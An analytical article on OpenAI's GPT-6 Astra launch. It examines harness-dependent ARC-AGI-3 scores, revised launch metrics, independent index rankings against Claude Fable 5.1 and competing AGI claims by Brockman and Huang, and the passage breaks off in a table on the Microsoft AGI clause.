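OpenAI's most striking result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in the same table. Anthropic had no ARC-AGI-3 result for Fable 5.1 when it released the model.

In the two older ARC-AGI tests, a model has to infer a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based puzzle games, and the model isn't told the rules or the goal. It receives a text version of the screen after each action, and has to work out from these screens what its controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

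The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. To set the standard, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve every game, but many do so inefficiently, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March.

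OpenAI published its post on the two settings in July, after Sol's poor result puzzled its staff. Its models write private reasoning before each action. ARC Prize's standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises earlier work and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

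ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. It calls OpenAI's arrangement the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at every level of effort (costs rounded to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
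|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Some accounts give 66% for the standard harness, a number from a launch-day post by François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests. It is not in the foundation's table, so 62.7% is the figure to use.

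Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. OpenAI therefore compared a new model that could remember its reasoning with an old one that couldn't. It disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, but the comparison spread without that detail. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology site TNW, admitted that the site's own launch coverage had repeated 99.9% against 7.8% with no caveat. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison mentioned both harnesses and pointed out that Fable 5 had no published result.

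Ted Sanders of OpenAI, a co-author of the July post, conceded the point on Hacker News, where readers had called the chart misleading. He said the company had no Sol score on the private games with the newer harness, and guessed that it would be about 30%. That would make the improvement 30% to 99%, which he still thought was pretty good. ARC Prize measured a like-for-like improvement from 7.8% to 62.7%.

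OpenAI defends the harness by arguing that the standard one handicaps models. The company says it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and Codex preserve by default, so a test that deletes that reasoning doesn't measure the models as people use them. Sanders added that OpenAI had not tuned the harness to the test. Any developer can switch on the same two settings.

ARC Prize accepts part of this. It thinks the two harnesses measure different things, and it now publishes both results, labelled. The standard harness puts every company's model behind the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

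This is a good defence of the 99.9%, but it weakens the comparison with Sol. If the standard harness badly understates what a model can do, then 7.8% badly understates Sol, and OpenAI knew this in July. But TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the same two settings raised Sol's score only to 38.3% on the public games, so most of the gap to 99.9% has to come from the model.

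A harness can greatly raise an older model's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, completed every level with Strands' open-source harness. That run doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with Astra, because Strands built its harness differently and ran the test itself. But it makes a near-perfect score much less distinctive, and is a good reason not to read the blank cell for Fable 5.1 as a defeat.

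ARC Prize's analysis of how Astra played is more informative than the headline score. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the moves it planned. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It stressed that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most real problems, and did not claim that Astra was AGI.

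The same dispute applies to the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that it had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI revised its launch post several times in the first two days. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with five metrics changed. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

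Several changes made Astra look better. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%, and Astra's error rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2%. Other changes helped competitors, including higher HealthBench Professional scores for two Claude models. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Variation of that size would not explain Fable 5.1's 9.8-point drop on FrontierMath.

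Most of the changes didn't last. The hallucination rate was back at 4.2% by the evening of 4 September. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score was 83% when Forlini's article appeared, and TNW reported that it had settled there, but OpenAI's post showed the original 87.8% again by 5 September.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may have switched to the high-effort score because its stated rule was to report the best result at any effort.

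Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing, a practice known as "benchmaxxing." Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the updates, because the model version, harness and grading often change until the last days before a launch. The reversals fit Chen's explanation better, since a company trying to flatter its model would have little reason to restore Fable 5.1's score.

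Chen also wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revise a result. OpenAI did this for one cybersecurity score, Sol's 5.5% on recent Chrome flaws. It now explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using the higher figure, Astra's score on that test would be a little over three times Sol's, down from about seven times. OpenAI added no such note about Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score.

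## How independent rankings placed the two models

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, scored Astra on the day OpenAI released it. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model at 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on a different index. Each index combines several test results into one score, and the two can disagree without either being wrong.

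### Why two sound indices can disagree

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. Its makers choose the tests, put the results on a common scale and decide how much each test counts, and the choice of weights alone can change which model ranks first.

A hypothetical index of just two tests, using the scores OpenAI published for both models, would rank them differently depending on how it weighted the tests. Fable 5.1 leads 65.0 to 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Astra leads 97.6 to 87.8 on FrontierMath Tier 4. With equal weights, Astra would lead the index 77.4 to 76.4, but if Humanity's Last Exam counted for 60%, Fable 5.1 would lead 74.1 to 73.4.

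The lead changes hands at the point where Fable 5.1's advantage on the exam (7.8 points) exactly offsets Astra's advantage on FrontierMath (9.8 points). If *w* is the weight of the exam, that point is:

7.8*w* = 9.8(1 − *w*), so *w* = 9.8 ÷ 17.6 ≈ 0.557

Fable 5.1 therefore leads once the exam has more than about 56% of the weight. Nothing about the models makes 50% a more correct weight than 60%. The result also depends on which scores are used. With the 83% that OpenAI briefly listed for Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, the exam would need about 65% of the weight for Fable 5.1 to lead.

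Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. Epoch AI instead fits one statistical model to all its data, for old and new AI models together, and infers each benchmark's difficulty from how the AI models scored on it. Success on a hard benchmark is then stronger evidence of general ability than success on an easy one. Some of the data come from developers, who may publish only their best results, so Epoch adds its own tests and scores from independent leaderboards.

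The two indices also use different kinds of test. Epoch uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out those that report Elo ratings. Under Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, a model gains points when graders prefer its work to another model's. By 9 September, two Elo-rated tests of office work made up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, and Fable 5.1 led on both. That is one good reason to expect Fable 5.1 to do better on that index than on Epoch's.

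### Astra's score on launch day

Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points on launch day, slightly less than the gap between their rounded scores. Vellum lists the scores to one decimal place, with Fable 5.1 at 65.7, Opus 5 at 63.1, Fable 5 at 62.1 and Astra at 61.2. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was also ahead of Astra, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was close behind Astra at 59.

Astra's total matched Sol's because gains on some tests cancelled losses on others.

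| Test | What it covers | Astra compared with Sol | In the index on 3 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | Wrong answers where the model could have declined | Down from 92% to 51% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | Up 4 points | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | Up 6 points | Yes |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects that would take weeks | Up about 80 Elo points | No |
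| GDPval-AA v2 | Work tasks from 44 occupations | Down about 80 Elo points | Yes |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support | Down 2–3 points | Yes |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Down 2–3 points | Yes |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | Down 2–3 points | Yes |

The fall in the hallucination rate probably matters most to users. A model can lower this rate by refusing to answer more often, but Astra also gave more correct answers.

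Astra improved on AA-Briefcase and got worse on GDPval-AA by about the same amount. Of these two tests of office work, the index included only GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis had adapted from OpenAI's own dataset. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* converts GDPval-AA results to the common scale by subtracting 500 from the Elo rating and dividing by 2,000, so a loss of 80 Elo points lowered Astra's score on that test by 4 percentage points. On AA-Briefcase, graders rated Astra's analysis well above Sol's, but Sol still led every model on presentation.

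Latent Space reported that Astra's score, level with its predecessor's, became a major source of scepticism about the model, although some people doubted the index instead. They had some reason to, because an index that puts a company's largest model level with its predecessor, and two points above a Flash model, may be poor at separating the best models. But Fable 5.1's lead on the index was still a problem for OpenAI's claim to have the world's most intelligent model.

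### Coding and the cost of a task

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which tests each model in a coding tool. Fable 5.1 led with a score of 70 in Claude Code. Astra scored 67 in Codex, two points more than Sol and about the same as Opus 5, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Fable 5.1 and Astra each ran in their own company's tool, so the tools may account for part of the three-point gap.

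Astra's advantage was that it needed far fewer tokens. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for each of Astra's tokens as for Sol's, but at maximum effort Astra used only about a third as many on the coding tasks:

⅓ × 2.5 ≈ 0.83

By this arithmetic, Astra should have cost about 17% less than Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that the two cost about the same. The difference could come from rounding or from the mix of tokens, since cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price. Customers got a slightly better coding agent for about the same price. Astra matched Fable 5's score at less than half the cost per task.

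The saving was much smaller on the Intelligence Index. Astra wrote only about 10% fewer tokens than Sol, and each task cost 75% more. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for every type of token, so the cost would have risen by 125% if only the tokens written were billed (0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25). The actual increase of 75% means that Astra's token use, weighted by price, fell by 30% (1.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.70). Astra must therefore have saved more on the text it read than on the text it wrote.

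For each test in the index, Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of input, cached text, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It averages these figures using the same weights as the index, so changing the tests changes the cost as well as the score. Astra cost $1.67 per task on 3 September, the day before Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

### The revisions of the Intelligence Index

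On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI that asks models professional questions about 100 long documents. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the best models were already scoring near the maximum. The share of private tests, whose questions or answers developers cannot see, doubled to 40% of the index. Artificial Analysis wanted the tasks to be more realistic and the results harder for companies to game.

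Fable 5.1 still led, but Astra was now second and four points ahead of Sol. Improvado (2026), a marketing software company that compared the two flagships, cites scores of 57 for Fable 5.1 and 55 for Astra. The scores were lower than before because the tests had become harder.

Artificial Analysis revised its index at an awkward time, one day after publishing a result that many people found implausible, and Astra beat Sol on both of the new tests. The company said it had been planning the changes for months as part of a larger update. It said it had held them back to keep the index stable during major launches, but decided that progress was now too fast to wait. It had also changed the index in June, giving more weight to agentic tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

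Some evidence supports this account. AA-Briefcase was already on the company's launch-day page for Astra, so nobody created it afterwards to raise the model's score. Removing GPQA Diamond was also reasonable, since both flagships score above 90% on it. The revised index is probably better than the old one. But Artificial Analysis chose which tests to add after it had seen Astra's results, and a timetable fixed in advance would have avoided suspicion about that choice.

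A second revision soon removed Fable 5.1's lead. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced an older version of Terminal-Bench with Terminal-Bench 4.0, and τ³-Banking with its own version of Zapier's AutomationBench. The two new tests together account for 15% of the weight. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, followed by Opus 5 at 51, Fable 5 at 50, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and Sol at 47.

The tie conceals quite different strengths. These six tests, with 60% of the weight, show where each model led in early September:

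| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 15% | 1,562 | 1,662 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 10% | 1,580 | 1,764 |
| SciCode | 10% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 59.1% | 52.0% |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 68.5% | 59% |

Astra's seven-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is worth about 0.7 points in the overall index, because the test has a tenth of the weight. OpenAI's launch table showed a gap of only about two points, but Fable 5.1's score in that table came from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis ran both models three times per task in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works with any company's model, so its result is better evidence for Astra than OpenAI's comparison. It still isn't a pure measure of ability, because Fable 5.1 ran with its safeguards on.

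AutomationBench-AA also supports OpenAI's published result. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit on this test, but no credit for a task if the model breaks one of the task's rules. Astra fully completed 41.6% of the 657 private tasks and Fable 5.1 fully completed 32.1%, very close to the scores in OpenAI's table.

The tie breaks in Fable 5.1's favor when the tests are weighted for particular professions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses a slightly later version of the index, puts Fable 5.1 ahead at maximum effort in finance and accounting (56 to 55), strategy and operations (60 to 57), law (60 to 59) and healthcare (58 to 52). These four indices leave out Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks on which Astra is strong, and rely more on tests of office work. That makes them more relevant to a buyer such as a law firm, which has little need for command-line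 work.

### What the same score cost

By the time the two models were level on quality, cost was the clearest difference between them. The same comparison gives a score and a cost per task at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Astra, score | Astra, cost per task | Fable 5.1, score | Fable 5.1, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 53 | $3.26 | 53 | $7.63 |
| Extra high | 52 | $2.31 | 53 | $5.98 |
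| High | 51 | $1.73 | 51 | $3.91 |
| Medium | 50 | $1.54 | 49 | $2.98 |
| Low | 46 | $0.82 | 47 | $2.37 |

Artificial Analysis emphasised the costs at maximum effort, where Astra is 57% cheaper. That slightly exaggerates the saving, because Fable 5.1 also scores 53 at the extra-high setting, which costs $5.98 instead of $7.63. Compared with that setting, Astra is 45% cheaper. At high effort, where both models score 51, Astra is 56% cheaper.

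The developers' list prices were the same, so this difference comes mainly from how many tokens each model uses and how many of them the provider has cached. It may not hold for every kind of work. Anthropic charges much less than OpenAI for cached text, which helps customers who repeatedly send the same long documents and need only short answers. Astra's cost per task had almost doubled since launch day, from $1.67 to $3.26, because the new tests required more work, not because its price had changed.

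On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its article on Astra, which was much more favourable to the model than the 3 September version. The main finding was now that Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on both indices, at about 40% of the cost on the Intelligence Index and about 60% on the Coding Agent Index. The company had said it would soon add Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the coding index, which probably explains why Fable 5.1 lost its three-point lead there.

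### Epoch AI's index

On 16 September, Epoch AI gave Astra 166 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.1 164 and Sol 162. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI calculated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's two-point lead equaled about seven weeks of progress at that rate. The uncertainty in such scores can easily be larger than two points. For o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, Epoch's 90% confidence interval ran from 145.3 to 148.5. Astra was probably ahead on this index, but a small change in the data could have reversed the order.

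The separate scores for mathematics and software engineering are more useful to someone choosing a model. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's lead in mathematics is consistent with its FrontierMath result, and Improvado adds that Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath's Erdős set, while Fable 5.1 solved none. The software engineering score is further evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra was the best model in that field. Artificial Analysis rated the two models equal in coding by then, but neither organisation had found Astra ahead overall in that field.

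Epoch's score for Astra changed more than once. Improvado's snapshot of 9 September, taken from a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 163. A week later Astra had fallen to 166 and Fable 5.1 had risen to 164. Epoch has since put Astra back at 169.

Epoch recalculates its whole index as new models and results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. But Epoch describes such shifts as slight, and Astra's score moved three points, which is more than the gap between the two flagships. New results for Astra are a likelier cause of most of that change. Epoch needs only four benchmark results to publish a score, so one more can considerably change the score of a model that is a few days old.

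Astra led by six points in the early figures and by two points a week later. Both sets of figures are correct, so any claim about the size of its lead should include a date.

### Human preferences and long tasks

LMArena, which ranks models largely by users' votes, has a separate leaderboard for agents. Fable 5.1 was first on 9 September with 14.51% and Astra was second with 12.55%, according to Improvado. The margins of error overlapped, so this is weak evidence that people preferred Fable 5.1's work, though it agrees with the Elo-rated tests of office work.

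METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Neither index captures this directly, but when Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still held, Astra's two-point lead would mean it could handle tasks about a third longer than Fable 5.1 could. METR had not published a time horizon for either model by 9 September, so there was no way to check.

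## Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI

Greg Brockman talked about AGI in a closed press briefing shortly before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) called Brockman's closing line "unusually direct." Most of his earlier remarks in the briefing were more hedged.

Each reporter quoted a different part of the briefing, and some of the best quotations are second-hand. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays the Washington Post's, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes The New Stack's.

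| Claim | Brockman's words | Account |
|---|---|---|
| He believes OpenAI has reached AGI | "For me personally, I do think we're there." | Android Authority |
| It is fair to think that an era has begun | "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | Forlini |
| Astra may turn out to be the first AGI | "I think it might be about this model" | Axios |
| People should judge for themselves | "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" | The Next Web |
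| AGI has no sharp boundary | "gray, fuzzy thing" | Siegler |
| The closing line | "Welcome to the AGI era." | Axios |

These statements can all be true together, since Brockman held a personal belief, thought other people could reasonably share it, and left them free to disagree. But some of the statements assert much more than others. "We're there" is a claim about what OpenAI has already built. The remark about "this model", which Gizmodo quoted from Wired, was a forecast of how people will look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, so nobody could check it in September.

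Brockman also said that AGI had arrived gradually, although he had once expected a single big moment. If the abilities built up over several models, which one counts as the first AGI depends on where you draw the line. Brockman seemed relaxed about this and told reporters that it was reasonable to call Astra the first.

Brockman had already taken the same hedged view before reporters pressed him. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said the moment that everyone would recognise had never come.

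Some outlets attributed his opinion to the company. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that the model "meaningfully approximates" AGI, and Franzen wrote that the company thought Astra likely marked AGI's onset. Android Authority was more careful, reporting that Brockman gave his own view and did not declare Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

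### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's official definition of AGI, in its April 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

Press accounts of the launch often changed OpenAI's definition of AGI. Forlini wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. Requiring all work makes the test harder, but letting a system match humans rather than outperform them makes it easier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) left out "highly autonomous," which is probably the hardest condition for Astra to meet.

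The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans." OpenAI has used that phrase, as the Australian technology publication Information Age noted, but the Charter defines AGI in terms of work.

### Astra measured against the Charter

Computer use was Brockman's main reason for speaking of a new era. He told Stratechery that OpenAI already had the idea in 2015 of an AI that works through screen pixels, keyboard and mouse. Such a system could in principle attempt anything a person does on a computer. In another interview from before Astra, he predicted that AGI would still be "jagged," meaning much better at some things than others, but would manage almost any intellectual task on a computer, according to a transcript on Versolexis.

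Astra fell well short of that. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which gives partial credit, so it must have left at least 27% of the tasks unfinished, and probably more. In OpenAI's results, it failed 58.6% of the tasks on AutomationBench, the all-or-nothing test of office work. Artificial Analysis found almost the same failure rate.

People make mistakes in office work too, so a failure rate alone doesn't show whether Astra outperforms them. It does count against calling Astra "highly autonomous," because if more than half of the jobs come back with something missing or wrong, somebody has to check all of them.

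The OSWorld results also fit Brockman's remark about bits and pieces much better than the idea that Astra was the first AGI. On the same subset of tasks, Astra scored 72.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, and Claude Opus 5, which was already available, scored 70.2%. It is hard to explain why 72.6% would be enough for AGI if 70.2% was not. Astra's gain over Sol was larger in speed than in score.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to the Charter's wording because it directly measures economically valuable work, and OpenAI designed it to compare a model's work with that of professionals. TechRepublic found it odd that the launch materials left out GDPval when the company's president was announcing the AGI era. It added that the omission does not invalidate Astra's other results.

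The version of the test that Artificial Analysis runs makes the omission look worse. Astra's Elo rating there was about 80 points below Sol's and 184 points below Fable 5.1's. Under the usual Elo formula, the share of comparisons that Fable 5.1 should win against Astra is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−184/400)) ≈ 0.74

The same formula gives Sol about 61% against Astra. These ratings only compare models with one another, so they can't show how any of them would do against a person. But if graders prefer the predecessor's output on a test of paid work, that test doesn't support the claim that Astra was the model that reached AGI.

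Astra did outperform people on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody earns a living from those puzzle games, so the result says little about the Charter's test.

The definition doesn't say whether "work" includes physical jobs such as nursing or construction, which a model that operates software can't do. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "economically valuable" contains a value judgement, since the value of a job depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She thought "generally smarter than humans" was no better, because it doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools.

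Johnson did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, since she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good objection to announcing AGI, but it applies equally to announcing that Astra is definitely not AGI. The published results support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the Charter's definition, and that the model was still unreliable on the tests closest to that definition.

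### The well-educated adult and other tests

A widely cited alternative definition of AGI is an AI that can match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ..." Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, paired this definition with a ten-point list by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

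Of the items on the list, Astra has the strongest evidence for the video game, because it did well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although those are only small puzzles. None of the launch benchmarks tests whether a model can follow a film. The screenplay is a strange item for a test about well-educated adults because hardly any of them could write one, so a model could fail the list and still meet the definition.

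Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI," however astounding the models are. He had spent the weekend getting GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience shows what people were right to worry about, but not how Astra would have done.

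Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he gave no examples. He also objected to relying on ARC-AGI-3, which he said measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. He expects that no single test will ever settle whether a system is AGI, because the G stands for "general."

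ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, had not claimed that the test settled the question of AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet, according to The Next Web.

The Stratechery interviewer proposed another test: whether a model keeps learning after its training ends. Today's models mostly rely on written notes that they can consult later. Brockman replied that it makes no difference whether a memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad, as long as the system behaves like something that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He thought notes had already worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

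That answer is reasonable, since an employer cares whether an assistant remembers an instruction, not how. But it treats AGI as a property of the model and its software together, and the wide gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much can depend on that software.

### Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived"

The most prominent person to agree was Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who left out the hedges. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on Sunday 6 September. In the rest of the post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces, he congratulated OpenAI, said that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and announced that another 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next." According to Roytburg, Huang deleted an earlier version that put the training figure at 300,000.

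Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company, Crusoe, built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI." The Next Web pointed out that the exchange was between the data centre's chip supplier and its builder. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he plainly did.

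Huang's incentive doesn't make him wrong, but it is a bigger problem that he had already announced the arrival of AGI twice before, by Fortune's count. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been reached, and defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. If AGI had already arrived in March, Astra can't have brought it about. TechSpot adds that on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless.

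His September post gave no definition of AGI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory pass Huang's March test, but that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, had built such a business.

Investors did not react as if AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on Tuesday 8 September, the first trading day after the post. Shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria took the rise as a sign that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead.

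Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI, since they also reflect competition, risk and interest rates. He would look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract their money. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors expected the economy to grow by 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%.

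Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. Halperin also cited a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. This is evidence about what investors expected, and they could be wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that a machine had just become able to do most of the economy's work.

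### What Altman and OpenAI said

Sam Altman was more guarded than Brockman. According to Last Week in AI, he told CNBC on launch day that Astra represented "a new capability level" and had already changed how he worked. He predicted "a boom of entrepreneurship, of creativity, of economic growth, of scientific discovery," which are large promises but don't depend on calling the model AGI.

In another interview that day, he said he was impressed when he asked Astra to research a complicated chip supply chain and it raised a part of the problem he hadn't thought to ask about, Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported. That is useful in an assistant, but one task chosen by an OpenAI executive is weak evidence.

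Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that people at OpenAI talked much more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He and Brockman agreed that AGI had no clear threshold, but they disagreed, at least in public, about whether it was worth announcing that OpenAI had reached it.

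OpenAI's official statements, both at the launch and afterward, did not repeat Brockman's remarks about AGI. The Next Web noted that OpenAI's own account of the launch listed benchmark results and did not use the term. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that called for extreme caution. Two days later, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website, repeated the launch claim that Astra was "the world's most intelligent and aligned model."

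Critics thought the phrase was mainly meant to boost sales. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, argued that because nobody can agree on what AGI means, Brockman was treating it as the marketing term it had become. He found this flippant. He wrote that every headline would carry the quotation, people would expect the world to change overnight, and the backlash against AI would grow when it didn't. He was more interested in older models having helped to supervise Astra's training, because such work could speed up AI development.

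The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* connected the phrase with OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Walsh accepted Altman's description of AGI as a marketing term but said it was not so meaningless to OpenAI, which in his view needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial motive to claim AGI. But that motive does not explain well why OpenAI left AGI out of the launch post and left the claim to a personal remark by its president.

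### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies," so Microsoft's commercial rights would stop once AGI arrived. Willison recounts a report in The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion in total.

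In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published a summary of the current terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
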